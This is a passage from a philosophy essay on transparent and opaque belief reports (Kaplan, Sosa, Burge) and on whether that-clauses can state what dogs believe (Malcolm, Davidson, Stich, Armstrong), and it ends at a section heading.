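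The belief in line 2 is odd, since it is close to a truth of logic, but Kaplan shows that the example doesn't depend on this. Ralph might believe that all members of the American Communist Party are spies without knowing any of them. He would then believe that the shortest member is a spy, which is not trivial. He needn't have any views about height either. No two people are born at exactly the same place and time, so we could order the spies by birth and use a description of the first.

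Kaplan thought the problem was that denotation relates a name to a thing without involving the believer, Ralph. "The shortest spy" denotes the same man whoever uses it, so if denotation were enough, anyone who could frame the description could have beliefs about him. We need a relation between a name, a thing and a particular believer.

Kaplan introduced this relation by comparing names with pictures. A photograph of one twin may look exactly like the other, but it is a photograph of the twin who stood in front of the camera. A police artist's sketch based on witness reports is a picture of the criminal even if it looks nothing like him. If the same artist draws Santa Claus from a poem, the result is not a picture of anybody, even if people dress up to match it. What a picture is of depends on how it came about, and Kaplan thought the same was true of names. A name is "of" someone for Ralph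 only if that person played the right part in how Ralph came to have it.

Pictures also differ in how much they show. A faded print of a man's back, in shadow, is less vivid than a clear full-length portrait. For Kaplan, a vivid name is the collection of images, names and partial descriptions that Ralph uses to bring someone to mind, provided it is rich enough that we would count Ralph as knowing the person if that person existed. Vividness depends only on what is in Ralph's mind, so he could have a very vivid name for someone he hallucinated.

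Kaplan's final definition uses both ideas. A name α represents x to S if and only if

- α denotes x,
- α is a name of x for S, and
- α is sufficiently vivid.

S believes of x that it is F if and only if some name α represents x to S and S believes the sentence "α is F".

The shortest spy had no influence on Ralph's description of him, so "the shortest spy" is not a name of him for Ralph, and we can't export it. Cohen (2008), in *Kaplan*, a set of notes for a philosophy course, adds that Ralph might still believe of the shortest spy that he is a spy. For example, Ralph might suspect a man he saw on a bus, who happens to be the shortest spy. But that belief wouldn't follow from his belief about heights.

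The third condition deals with a different case, in which Sherlock Holmes has just examined a murder victim. "The murderer" denotes the murderer, who caused what Holmes is looking at, so Kaplan counts the phrase as a name of him for Holmes. Without the third condition, it would already be true that there is someone whom Holmes believes to be the murderer. That should mean an arrest is coming, but Holmes has established only that there was a murder. As he collects evidence, his description of the murderer may become vivid enough to make the report true.

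Kaplan admits that vividness comes in degrees and varies with our interests, so his definition doesn't draw a sharp line. Requiring a vivid name also seems too strong. Cohen describes someone on the telephone who thinks, "You sound like Lauren Bacall." This is surely a belief about the person at the other end, although the thinker may know almost nothing else about her. An amnesiac who thinks "I am hungry" has a belief about himself but no vivid name for himself.

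Kaplan later gave up the demand that a believer be in close touch with the object. In 1968 he refused to grant himself beliefs about the first child born in the twenty-second century just by naming the child "Newman 1". In a later paper, "Dthat", he argued that he could assert something of the first child born in the twenty-first century by using that description as if he were pointing at someone. Cohen thinks this is a sleight of hand, and it does look like one, since adding a word to a description can't put Kaplan in a better position to know about the child.

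### The shortest man in the platoon

Ernest Sosa questioned whether exportation needs any fixed restrictions, using an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. A commanding officer tells a captain, "I think the shortest platoon member should go first tomorrow." The officer has no idea who that is. The captain knows it is Smith and tells him, "The CO thinks you should go first tomorrow." Nobody would object, yet the captain seems to have exported "the shortest platoon member" and then replaced it with "you". If that is legitimate, exporting "the shortest spy" seems equally legitimate. Sosa accepts that the shortest spy is someone Ralph believes to be a spy, although Ralph will never think of contacting the FBI.

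Graeme Forbes replies in the encyclopedia with an example of Kripke's. A child in a toy shop points at a stuffed animal and asks whether it is a goose. "No, it's a duck," his mother answers. Her answer is natural, but no real duck has stuffing, and Kripke concludes that what she says is not literally true. Forbes thinks that the captain's remark is also natural and false. Smith's going first would carry out the officer's wishes, and it is quicker to tell him so than to explain the reasoning. There is usually no such reason to say that Ralph believes the shortest spy to be a spy, so that report sounds wrong.

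This explains why the captain speaks as he does, but Sosa could accept the explanation and still hold that the remark is true. Both sides agree that the purpose of the conversation affects which transparent reports we find acceptable, but they disagree about whether it also affects which ones are true. Dorr (2014), in *Transparency and the Context-Sensitivity of Attitude Reports*, gives context a larger role. He defends the view that it is logically inconsistent to say that Superman is Clark Kent and that some people who believe that Superman flies do not believe that Clark Kent flies. But he argues that a speaker can still use this sentence literally without asserting anything false, because the context can affect each of its belief reports differently. If he is right, changing the name can change what a speaker asserts even though belief reports are transparent.

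### Burge: a kind of belief or a style of report?

So far, "transparent" has described a form of sentence, but Tyler Burge's 1977 paper "Belief De Re" is about a kind of belief. For Burge, a belief is de re (Latin for "about the thing") if describing it properly requires placing the believer in a contextual relation to an object that is not purely conceptual. Equivalently, the belief's content has an element that works like the word "this" and that we can't replace with a description. His later paper "Other Bodies" restates the view.

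Burge's example is Alfred, who sees an apple and truly believes of it that it is wholesome. If the apple in front of him had been a different one, identical in appearance but rotten inside, Alfred would have had the same experiences and been disposed to act in the same ways. But his belief would have been about the second apple, and it would have been false. Burge thinks that Alfred has the same belief content in both situations and applies it to different things. A description of how the apple looks would fit either apple, so it can't be what makes his belief about one rather than the other. The belief is about the first apple because that is the apple he is looking at.

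This handles the difficult cases better than vividness does. The person on the telephone is thinking about whoever is speaking to her, without needing a rich description of that person. Ralph has only a description of the shortest spy, with nothing like "that man" to go with it. Kaplan's second condition already required a suitable causal connection, but his first required the name to denote the object through its descriptive content. He conceded that our most vivid names rarely do this, because they nearly always contain mistakes, and he proposed cutting out the mistakes to see whether what remained was still vivid. Alfred's case raises another problem, since an entirely accurate description of the apple's appearance could still fail to single it out.

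Forbes counts a report as transparent if the speaker picks out the object however she chooses, whether or not the believer would accept her way of doing so. So it is true that the extraterrestrial who works at the *Daily Planet* is someone who Lois believes likes her, although the opaque version of that report seemed false. Forbes's definition doesn't mention any special relation between the believer and the object.

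We can't tell from the form of a report whether the belief is de re in Burge's sense. "Lois believes that Superman can fly" is an opaque report, but she believes it because she has seen him fly, so her belief has the connection to him that Burge has in mind. The captain's remark to Smith has the transparent form, although the commanding officer has never had anything to do with Smith. Crawford (2008) argues in *Quantifiers and propositional attitudes* that conflating distinctions of this sort is largely responsible for the view that exportation undermines Quine's account.

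It seems best to use "transparent" for the style of report, as Forbes does, and to say that such a report is literally true only if Burge's relation holds. This rules out the shortest spy case without requiring believers to know much about the things they think about. The drawback is that it makes what the captain told Smith false, and anyone who can't accept that will have to side with Sosa.

### What stays inside the that-clause

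The transparent form lets us replace only the term for the thing the belief is about. In "Of this apple, Alfred believes that it is wholesome", we can replace "this apple" with "the apple Alfred's sister bought" or "the oldest apple in the bowl", if those descriptions fit. Even if all and only the wholesome apples came from one orchard, we can't replace "wholesome" with "from that orchard", because Alfred may have no opinion about where the apple came from.

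Quine said explicitly that names of attributes remain opaque in his three-place form, and he thought they had to. There are no unicorns and no griffins, so "is a unicorn" and "is a griffin" are true of exactly the same things, namely none. If we could exchange predicates whenever they are true of the same things, anyone hunting unicorns would also be hunting griffins, but someone can hunt unicorns without hunting griffins. Kaplan's definition also makes the predicate opaque in reports of belief, because it leaves open which name α the believer uses but requires "is F" to appear in the sentence she believes.

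We can take more terms out of the predicate, but some predicate has to remain. Burge mentions Al, who believes that many masts are aluminium. Aluminium is the thirteenth element in the periodic table, but Al may not know this, so we can't safely substitute "the thirteenth element in the periodic table" for "aluminium" when we report his belief. We could try reporting instead that, of this mast and this metal, Al believes that the first consists of the second. Quine allowed for belief of two objects at once, as when Tom believes of Cicero and Catiline that the first denounced the second. Both of these reports still contain a predicate. "Consists of" specifies how Al takes the mast and the metal to be related, and if we removed it, we would have a list of the things his belief is about but not what he believes about them.

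Burge considers a similar proposal, that a belief about water might be a belief about the property of being water. He doesn't dispute it, because even if a report relates a thinker to that property, it also specifies how he thinks of it. The words that remain in the that-clause are therefore the ones we use to explain what he does. When we explain why Alfred reached for the apple, it matters a great deal that he thought it was wholesome, but not which of the two identical-looking apples it was.

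Burge denies that the right predicate depends only on what is going on inside the believer, using a thought experiment of Hilary Putnam's. Adam lives on Earth and has never learned any chemistry. His counterpart lives on a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is chemically different. The two men have the same experiences and are disposed to behave in the same ways, and both call the local liquid "water". But Adam's thoughts are about water, and his counterpart's are about something else, which Burge calls "twater". We would have to use different words in the that-clauses for the two men, although we couldn't tell which word to use from how they behave or how things seem to them.

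When we report that Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy, we don't have to choose between describing Ortcutt as the man in the brown hat and as the man at the beach, but we are still committed to Ralph's classifying him as a spy. Likewise, someone who follows Armstrong in using this form for dogs can take "the squirrel" and "the tree" out of the that-clause, but "is in" remains in the clause and has to match how the dog takes the two to be related.

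## Can a that-clause state what a dog believes?

A dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a nearby maple, but the dog doesn't notice. He runs on to the oak, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. Someone watching would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up that oak.

Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher, told this story in the early 1970s to show that dogs think. He held that the person at the window has exactly the kind of evidence such a report needs and is almost certainly right. Davidson retells the story in his 1982 paper "Rational Animals" (Bosnian translation: *Racionalne životinje*) and adds that the oak happens to be the oldest tree in sight. He asks whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, or that it went up the same tree as the last time the dog had chased it, and he finds such questions hard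 even to understand.

### Too many that-clauses, or none

Davidson's doubt comes from the opacity of belief reports. In steps, the argument is:

1. A that-clause distinguishes beliefs about one thing under different descriptions. Believing that the cat went up that oak is not the same as believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight.
2. Nothing that a creature without language does decides between such candidates.
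3. We are justified in using a that-clause to report a belief only if something favours it over its rivals.
4. So we are not justified in using that-clauses to report what creatures without language believe.

Couto (2022) illustrates the second premise with Fido, who wags his tail frantically when his owner gets home. Suppose that his owner is the President of the United States. We could explain the wagging by saying Fido believes that his owner is home, that the President is in the White House, or that the tallest man in the neighbourhood is in the President's official residence. We could ask a person which of these they believe. Davidson wrote in 1975 that unless a creature does something we can interpret as speech, we lack the evidence for "the fine distinctions we are used to making in the attribution of thoughts".

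Stich's argument concerns a different Fido, who watches his master bury a meaty bone in the back yard and then goes out and paws at the very spot. It seems obvious what he believes, but Stich thinks that the obvious report "cannot be quite right":

1. A that-clause credits the believer with the concepts that its words express.
2. Nobody has the concept of a bone without a fair number of beliefs about bones. The same goes for meat, yards and burying.
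3. Fido lacks these beliefs.
4. So it is false that Fido believes that there is a meaty bone buried in the yard.

To support the third premise, Stich assumes that Fido has no idea where bones come from or what they do in a body. Fido would take no interest in the tiny bones of the middle ear or the collarbone of a blue whale. He would also happily dig up a realistic plastic bone covered in meat-flavoured soya, and nothing we could do would count as explaining to him that it was a fake. Stich adds that we wouldn't attribute the belief to a human as incurably ignorant about bones as Fido.

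Davidson's argument works only if we can't choose among the many that-clauses that might state the dog's belief, while Stich's works only if we know enough about Fido to reject them all. Someone who agrees with Stich can answer Davidson's question about the oak by saying that the dog doesn't believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, because he knows nothing about the ages of trees, and doesn't believe that it went up an oak either. But Davidson thinks that if we ask what else a dog believes about trees, we soon reach beliefs that we have no idea how to test for. If he is right, Stich can't be sure of his third premise. From the two arguments together, we can conclude at most that each report is either unjustified or false.

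### Does it matter how the dog thinks of the tree?

Davidson relies heavily on his first premise, the opacity of that-clauses. If someone uses "believes" transparently, he questions whether they are attributing a belief at all.

Russellians such as Salmon disagree. If swapping two names for the same individual makes no difference to the truth of a report about Lois, it should make none to a report about a dog. Suppose the cat's owners call her Duchess and the neighbours call her Tibbles. Then "the dog believes that Duchess went up that tree" and "the dog believes that Tibbles went up that tree" attribute the same belief, so they are either both true or both false, and we don't need evidence to choose between them.

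This reply works less well for Davidson's own example. "The oldest tree in sight" is a description that picks out the oak by its age and visibility. Russellians can agree that a that-clause containing this description expresses a different proposition from one in which the speaker points at the oak and says "that", so they still have to say which of the two the dog believes. They could recommend using only names and pointing words for the things the dog's belief is about, as in "the dog believes that Duchess went up that". But "went up" would still have to match the dog's way of thinking, as the predicate does in a transparent report. Salmon's analysis also requires the believer to grasp a proposition in some way, and anyone who doubts that dogs have beliefs will doubt that they can do this.

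The reply therefore narrows Davidson's problem without removing it. It also has the same drawback as in Lois's case, since we may not be able to predict what the believer will do from a report that is neutral about ways of thinking.

### What the dog's behaviour can decide

The second premise, that nothing in the dog's behaviour favours one of the candidate that-clauses over another, seems too strong. If Fido's owner, the President, loses the next election, Fido will still greet him and will probably bark at his successor. This looks like evidence that Fido never thought of his owner as the President.

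Someone defending Davidson could reply that Fido hasn't heard the election result, so he still believes that the President is home but is now wrong about who the President is. This is a silly thing to say about a dog, but it fits everything Fido does. We explain behaviour with a whole set of beliefs, so we can attribute almost any belief if we adjust the others. But we could predict exactly the same tail-wagging without the extra beliefs about elections, which is a good reason to leave them out. The same reasoning counts against "the oldest tree in sight" if nothing the dog ever does depends on how old a tree is.

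Other candidates are harder to exclude, because dogs do respond to size, fur and height. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we could also say the dog believes that the small furry object is in the tree, or that it is in the tallest object in the yard. David Armstrong, Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, and José Bermúdez reply that we could choose between these candidates in a principled way by studying what the animal can tell apart under various conditions. If the right experiments are possible, the second premise is false, although we may still be claiming more than we know in most of our present reports.

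### People are hard to pin down too

The evidence doesn't fully settle what people believe, either. In Davidson's example, someone pulls on both ends of a piece of string. She may want to move the string in opposite directions, or she may be struggling against herself to find out which side will win. It helps if someone tells us that she only wants to break the string. But we have to interpret what people say as well as what they do, and Davidson held that different interpretations remain possible even given all the evidence.

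This causes trouble for the argument about dogs. If we can't justifiably report a dog's beliefs because several reports fit the evidence, then it seems we can't justifiably report a person's beliefs either. Couto regards this as a serious threat to Davidson, and thinks it is made worse by Davidson's view that knowledge of our own minds depends on knowledge of other minds. We might then have no reason to think that even we are rational.

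In an earlier paper, Couto replied that the evidence leaves less open when a creature can speak. She has since abandoned this view, because we cannot measure how much is left open and because speech never settles everything. She now argues that Davidson was asking what we need to know to interpret a creature, not what is going on inside its head. Language matters because it gives us standards for judging whether someone is acting for a reason. She admits that this may not answer the objection.

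The abandoned reply seems better in the case of the oak. If a woman had been chasing the cat, she could tell us that she thought it was in the oak and didn't know the oak was the oldest tree in sight. Perhaps we could interpret some of her words in more than one way, but we would have excellent evidence that she believed one thing and not the other. Davidson's argument depends only on this difference between her and the dog, which we can see without an exact scale.

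But this defence weakens Davidson's conclusion, because if justification comes in degrees, a report about a dog can be partly justified. We may be well justified in saying that the dog thinks the cat is up there, less justified in saying that he thinks of it as a cat, and not justified at all in saying that he thinks of the oak as the oldest tree in sight. Malcolm's report would then be more justified than Davidson allows, though less than Malcolm claimed.

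### Lack of evidence and lack of fact

The oak had a definite number of leaves when the dog reached it, though nobody will ever find out what it was. Perhaps there is also a definite answer to how the dog thought of the oak, even if we can never discover it. If so, the report that the dog thinks the cat went up that oak could be true although nobody is justified in making it.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Searle and Colin McGinn read Davidson as relying on the verificationist principle that a creature can't think if we can't establish exactly what it thinks. They reject the principle because a creature may be thinking even if we can't prove what it thinks.

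Davidson denies that he relies on any such principle. He assumes that an observer in favourable conditions can find out what someone else believes, but he thinks this commits him to much less than verificationism. The assumption doesn't imply that we can list the evidence necessary or sufficient to show that someone has a given thought, and it doesn't reduce thinking to behaviour or anything else. Nor does it make observation the only way to discover a thought, since people usually know their own beliefs without observing anything.

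This is a good defence of the argument as set out above, which concludes only that we aren't justified in making the report. We can reach that conclusion without saying what follows when evidence is unavailable. The defence is less convincing if Davidson wants to show that the dog lacks the belief, because he would then have to explain why the missing evidence isn't like the missing count of the leaves.

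One explanation is that there is nothing to discover. We know what would make it true that the oak had forty thousand leaves, but it is much less clear what would make it true that the dog thought of the oak as the oldest tree in sight. As Glock restates an objection he finds in Stich and Davidson, ascribing beliefs to animals is vacuous unless something counts as an animal's believing one specific content rather than another, and because animals lack language, nothing does. Glock says that few arguments against animal belief have held up over time, but that nobody has rebutted this one.

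Glock's version doesn't need verificationism, because its second premise is about what there is to know, not what we can find out. But that premise itself needs support. In *Davidson on believers*, Roskies argues against Davidson's view that only humans can think, and objects to this kind of step from language to thought. Even if both beliefs and sentences have definite, opaque contents, it doesn't follow that belief requires language, unless only language can provide such contents. Jerry Fodor, for example, thinks believers need an inner language of thought but not a language they can speak. If he is right and dogs have such an inner language, its symbols could settle how the dog thinks of the oak, even if we never learn to read them.

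The dog may also have a belief even if nothing settles exactly what it believes. A child's drawing can clearly show a cat in a tree without showing whether the tree is an oak or a maple. The drawing isn't defective because it leaves open a detail that we would have to decide if we described the scene in words. If the dog's belief is like this, the person at the window is wrong only because their report is too specific. Glock's first premise would then require more detail than a belief needs.

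### Did Davidson deny that dogs think?

Couto thinks these critics are attacking a view Davidson didn't hold. She reads him as a sceptic who thought that dogs may have beliefs, but that we can never confirm they do because they can't speak. On this view, reports of Fido's beliefs may help us predict what he does, but this doesn't confirm them, because we may be able to explain the same behaviour without mentioning beliefs.

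Davidson uses a heat-seeking missile to show that a useful explanation can be false. An onlooker who knows nothing about missiles may have no better way to explain its path than to suppose that it wants to destroy a plane. The onlooker would be justified in saying so but would be wrong. Davidson's better explanation is that the missile's designers wanted it to destroy planes. He accepts that animals behave far more like us than missiles do, and that we often have no better way to explain what they do than by attributing beliefs and desires to them.

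Couto has good evidence for her reading. In "Rational Animals", Davidson says his points about opacity and background beliefs suggest only that "there probably can't be much thought without language". In a later discussion of monkeys' warning cries, he says we can explain what the monkeys do without attributing beliefs to them, but adds, "I am not arguing that they don't have intentions or beliefs".

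Other passages are hard to reconcile with it. In a footnote to "Rational Animals", Davidson says he had given the paper as a lecture under a title to the effect that animals can't think. He calls the title tendentious because he had argued, as he does again in the paper, that only creatures with language can think. Couto quotes the next sentence, in which Davidson says that only men and women have anything enough like a language to justify attributing such thoughts to them. Read on its own, that sentence is about justification, but the one before it is about who can think. In the main text, Davidson says his thesis is that a creature can't have a thought unless it has a language. He ends by saying that only those who communicate in language are rational, and by "rational" he just means having beliefs, desires and other such attitudes.

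Davidson seems to have denied that dogs think, but not because of his example of the oldest tree in sight. He says that the considerations about opacity don't prove that thought requires language. He argues for that conclusion from the claim that a believer must have the concept of belief, and he admits that he doesn't know how to prove every step of that argument either. So Couto is right about what the argument from opacity establishes, even if she is wrong about what Davidson believed. The argument from opacity gives us a reason to doubt that we are justified in choosing one fine-grained that-clause over another, but no reason to think that every such report is false or that the dog believes nothing.

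### How much must Fido know about bones?

If Stich is right, a justified report isn't possible, because no ordinary that-clause about bones is true of Fido. The Russellian reply doesn't help, because the words that cause the problem, "bone" and "buried", aren't names of particular things.

The natural objection is to the second premise. People have beliefs about things they understand only partly, as Al does about aluminium and Adam about water. Most people who believe there is a bone in their fish couldn't say much about how bones grow, and a good plastic bone might fool them. If partial mastery is enough for them, perhaps it is enough for Fido, who can recognise typical bones, remember where they are and make plans to get them.

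Stich can reply that his standard doesn't depend on how much someone happens to know. An ignorant adult could learn the difference between a real bone and a plastic one, whereas nothing would count as teaching it to Fido. But having a concept may not require the ability to improve it. A man with severe dementia might be unable to learn anything new about bones but still pick them carefully out of his fish. Few people would hesitate to say that he believes there is a bone in it.

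Stich could answer that the man fully understood what bones were before he became ill. Partial mastery may also depend on other people. The child who says "Daddy is a doctor" uses a word that the adults around her understand, and she will usually let them correct her. This gives us a reason to say that she has an imperfect grasp of *our* concept. Fido shares no word with us, so we can't correct his use of one. We need some other reason to say that he partly grasps the concept of a bone, rather than fully grasping a different concept that covers both bones and convincing fakes.

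The choice between Fido's concept and ours can affect whether the belief we attribute to him is true. Suppose that the master secretly buried the plastic bone covered in soya. If Fido believes that there is a bone in the yard, he is wrong. If he believes only that there is one of *those* in the yard, where "those" covers everything he treats as a bone, he is right. Davidson's choice between descriptions of one tree makes no such difference for Malcolm's dog. The cat is in the maple, so the dog's belief is false whether we report it as the belief that the cat is in the oak, in the oldest tree in sight or in the tree it climbed last time.

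### Finding a word for Fido's concept

Stich thinks that even if we found out exactly what Fido's concept covers, we would be no closer to stating what Fido believes. Stich imagines that psychologists spend years on this and eventually produce a list of shapes, textures, colours and organic molecules. Fido treats something as a bone when and only when it has all the properties on the list. We still couldn't say that Fido believes there is an object in front of him with those properties, because only someone who knew a good deal of geometry and chemistry could believe that.

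This rules out putting the list inside the that-clause, but not using a new word there. Bermúdez and others have suggested that we stipulate meanings for the words in our reports so that we attribute no more to an animal than we need to capture how it thinks. We could introduce "chewbone" for whatever Fido treats as a bone, and say that he believes that there is a chewbone in the yard. The psychologists would use their list to discover which things are chewbones, but Fido wouldn't need to know what is on it, just as Adam doesn't need to know the chemical composition of water.

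Stich could object that we know which things the new word "chewbone" applies to, but not how Fido thinks of them. Two concepts can apply to exactly the same things and still differ, so the word may not capture his way of thinking. This objection is fair if a that-clause has to convey the whole of a believer's way of thinking. But if it only has to classify things as the believer does and fit how he acts towards them, a stipulated word may be good enough.

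Stich's argument rests on the principle that we are comfortable attributing a specific belief to someone only if we can assume that they share a large part of our network of beliefs on the subject. The less they share, the clearer it becomes that they lack our concepts. Since people can share more or less of our network, it would be surprising if reports suddenly became false at some point. Fido shares some of our beliefs about bones. He expects them to stay where they were buried and to taste good, and he doesn't expect them to run away. "Fido believes that there is a bone in the yard" may therefore be roughly right, in the way that a map can be roughly right about a coastline.

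Stich's conclusion is justified only on a strict account of what it takes to have a concept. On that account, reports of a dog's beliefs that use ordinary words such as "bone" and "yard" are false. On a more lenient account, some of them are true. If having a concept is a matter of degree, the reports are more or less accurate, and we can make them more accurate by changing the words.

### A belief that nobody can state

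Even if no that-clause can state the content of Fido's mental state, we can ask whether that state is a belief. Stich thinks that our ordinary idea of belief combines the role of a belief with a content that we can state. In people we know well, the two nearly always occur together. Fido's state has the role but not a content that we can state. Stich thinks there is no answer to whether it is a belief, because our ordinary idea doesn't specify which of the two is essential.

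He finds drawbacks on both sides. If we say that Fido has beliefs, we have to accept beliefs that we can't classify as true or false. We normally say that Jones's belief that *p* is true if and only if *p*, but we can't apply this to Fido when we have nothing to put in place of "*p*". It would also be hard to call Fido rational. Good reasoning generally leads from true beliefs to true beliefs, and this makes no sense if his beliefs are neither true nor false.

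If we say that Fido doesn't have beliefs, then whether a creature is a believer depends on how closely its mental states resemble our beliefs. Stich thinks that no serious science of behaviour could use such a distinction. Two creatures could work in the same way, with perception, desire and inference affecting their mental states alike, and only one would count as a believer. People whose outlook was different enough from ours wouldn't be believers either.

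The first set of drawbacks seems less serious than Stich suggests. A belief can be true even if we can't state the conditions under which it would be true. If the theory that Stich's future scientist teaches is correct, it is correct whether or not we can express it. In Malcolm's story, we can even tell that the dog has made a mistake without settling how he thinks of the oak, because he has gone to the wrong tree.

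To show that the dog has no belief, an opponent needs a premise that neither argument about that-clauses provides. One candidate is that we can state the content of every belief, but this would also rule out the future scientist's beliefs. The other is Davidson's claim that only a creature with the concept of belief can have beliefs, which would exclude the dog even if we had the perfect words for what he thinks about the oak.

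## Does the transparent form avoid the problem?

Instead of "the dog thinks that the cat went up that oak", the person at the window could say "that oak is the tree the dog thinks the cat went up", which leaves open how the dog thinks of the oak. David Armstrong, an Australian philosopher, proposed in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973) that our reports of animal belief work this way, or at least should. Stich thinks the proposal fails, but in an instructive way.

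### Armstrong's proposal

Armstrong's example is "the dog believes that his master is at the door". He accepts that the dog doesn't have our concepts of these things. The sentence claims only that the dog has a belief of the form R(a, b), where

- a is a concept of the dog's that picks out the same man as our words "the dog's master",
- b is a concept of the dog's that picks out the same door as our words "the door", and
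- R is a concept of the dog's that applies to the same pairs of things as our word "at", or to much the same pairs.

Perhaps the dog's concept of the man consists mostly of a smell and a footstep. The dog needn't know that the man owns him, or that doors have hinges. The report is true if the dog's concepts and our words refer to the same man, the same door and the same relation.

This would answer both arguments against using that-clauses for dogs. Davidson asked whether the dog thinks of the oak as the oldest tree in sight, but we can make a transparent report without answering that. Stich complained that Fido lacks our concept of a bone, but a transparent report implies only that he has a concept of his own. We also wouldn't have to change how we talk. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Armstrong's view is that when we say Fido believes that the cat is up the tree, we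 already mean only to pick out the state of affairs that his belief is about.

Armstrong still considered the opaque report more basic, because it gives the content actually in the believer's mind. He called the transparent report "a way of talking about beliefs without actually saying what their content is", which is useful when we don't know the exact content. He thought we could eventually discover the exact content of a dog's beliefs, though it might take animal psychologists generations.

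### Stich's invented verb

An ordinary transparent report lets us replace the terms for the man and the door with others that refer to the same things. Armstrong also needs to be able to replace "at", because the dog's concept may have nothing in common with ours except the things it applies to. Stich objects that no English construction allows that replacement.

Suppose Jones believes that the department chairman is going to sit in on his class and, by coincidence, the people who are going to sit in on it are exactly the people who have seen a giant panda give birth. If we could exchange predicates that are true of the same things, it would follow that Jones believes the chairman has seen a giant panda give birth. That doesn't follow, however we read the sentence about Jones's belief. So our everyday reports about dogs can't work in the way Armstrong describes.

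Stich calls this objection superficial, because Armstrong could admit that English lacks the construction and simply add it. Stich adds it for him, as a new verb, "believes*":

"S believes* that R(a₁, …, aₙ)" is true if and only if there are terms a₁′, …, aₙ′ that denote the same things as a₁, …, aₙ, and a predicate R′ that is true of the same things as R (or nearly the same), such that "S believes that R′(a₁′, …, aₙ′)" is true as an opaque report.

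By this definition, Jones does believe* that the chairman has seen a panda give birth. This result sounds absurd but is harmless as long as we remember that "believes*" doesn't describe how Jones thinks of what the chairman is going to do. A worse problem is that the definition has no counterpart to Kaplan's requirement that an object play a part in how the believer came to think of it. Ralph believes that the shortest spy is a spy, so if the shortest spy is Smith, Ralph believes* that Smith is a spy. Armstrong's defenders could add Kaplan's requirement. They could also require the two predicates to match in every situation the believer might meet, and not just by coincidence, which would rule out the panda example.

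The new verb has an advantage that Stich doesn't mention. It can let us classify a dog's belief as true or false even if we can't state its content, which he worried we couldn't do. If the dog's concepts pick out the same man, door and relation as our words do, his belief is true if his master is at the door and false if he isn't. The phrase "or nearly the same" weakens this result. If the master has buried the plastic bone, Fido may believe* that there is a bone in the yard. That belief would be false, although Fido hasn't made a mistake by his own standards.

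### Is there an opaque report underneath?

Stich's more serious objection is to the end of the definition, by which a dog believes* something only if some opaque report about the dog is true. He argues that there is no such report. Not even a complete list of the features by which Fido recognises bones would give us anything to put after "Fido believes that". If Stich is right, every claim that a dog believes* something is false by definition. More information about dogs from Armstrong's generations of psychologists wouldn't help, because the obstacle is how we assign content to beliefs.

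But the objection depends on how Stich wrote the definition. He requires suitable terms and a suitable predicate, and hence a sentence that we could put in a that-clause. Armstrong's wording mentions only the dog's concepts, and a dog might have a concept that picks out the man at the door even if no language has a word for it. We could rewrite the condition to say that the dog believes* that his master is at the door if he has a belief whose component concepts pick out that man, that door and that relation. The dog could then meet the condition even if nobody could state his belief in an opaque report. He would still need concepts, but Stich grants, for the sake of argument, that Fido has one if he can tell bones from everything else. Armstrong would have to give up his prediction that we will eventually put the exact content into words, but the transparent report doesn't depend on that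 prediction.

Ludwig's suggestion in *Triangulation Triangulated* (2011) would meet Stich's demand in the opposite way, by supplying many correct opaque reports. We can measure temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and neither is the one correct scale, because somebody has to choose a zero and a unit. Ludwig takes this comparison from Davidson and applies it to dogs. Our concepts belong to a richer structure than a dog's, so we can map ours onto his in many adequate ways, each relative to some arbitrary starting choices. "The cat is in the oak" and "the cat is in the oldest tree in sight" might be like two scales for the same state of the dog.

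The comparison is of limited help. We can convert 20°C into 68°F because we know how the scales relate to each other. With a dog, we would first have to find out which differences between our sentences correspond to no difference in the dog. The tree's age probably makes no difference to him, but whether the cat climbed the same tree last week may matter a great deal.

### Davidson's reply

In "Rational Animals", Davidson considered the suggestion that we use the transparent form and say that the dog thinks, of that oak, that the cat went up it. He agreed that the speaker then doesn't have to produce a description of the oak that the dog would accept. But he thought the report still implies that the dog believes this under some description of the tree, and he asked what sort of description could suit a dog.

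Armstrong can agree that the dog must think of the tree in some way, since his proposal mentions the concepts by which the dog does so. Kaplan's analysis of transparent reports also implies that the dog must think of the tree in some way. They disagree with Davidson about whether we can safely leave that way of thinking unspecified. Perhaps we can if we only want to say something true, but we usually report beliefs to explain what somebody does.

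### The dog and the beekeeper

In an invented example, a dog called Bruno greets his master, Henrik, in the hall every evening. One evening Henrik comes home in a beekeeper's suit and veil, smelling strongly of smoke and limping from a sting. Bruno growls and backs away. Between growls, he trots to the window where he always watches for Henrik, and whines. He doesn't recognise Henrik, so he is still waiting for him and hasn't changed his mind about him.

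Since Henrik is the man in the veil, two transparent reports are true at the same time:

- Of Henrik, Bruno believes that he is friendly.
- Of Henrik, Bruno believes that he is dangerous.

They are consistent for the same reason as the transparent reports about Lois, and here too we can replace any term for the man with any other.

Now Henrik kneels and holds out his hand. The two reports give us as much reason to expect Bruno to lick it as to bite it. And if Henrik lifts the veil and Bruno rushes over to him, we can't explain the change by saying that Bruno believes of Henrik that he is friendly, because Bruno already believed that of him while growling.

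The natural explanation is that Bruno thinks the man in the veil is dangerous and doesn't realise that this man is his master. But we can no longer swap "the man in the veil" and "his master", so we have gone back to an opaque report. Davidson can ask what Bruno knows about veils, and Stich can ask whether Bruno has the concept of a master.

Adding more transparent reports doesn't help. Bruno believes of Henrik that he smells of smoke, and also believes of Henrik that he smells of soap, as he does on all other evenings. Extending this list wouldn't show which of the beliefs go together. Bruno growls because he connects the danger with the smoke and the friendliness with the soap, which is a fact about how he thinks of Henrik.

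Armstrong therefore faces a dilemma. If we leave out the dog's way of thinking, our report may be true, but it can't explain what the dog does in a case like this. If we include it, we can explain the behaviour, but we have to find words for how the dog thinks.

The dilemma matters less in ordinary cases. If Bruno has only one way of thinking of Henrik, or if all his ways of thinking of Henrik lead to the same behaviour, we can explain why Bruno wags his tail by saying that, of Henrik, Bruno believes that he is at the door. Most of our reports about pets are probably like this. They explain behaviour only because we assume that the animal has recognised what is in front of it.

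### Ways of thinking that are not descriptions

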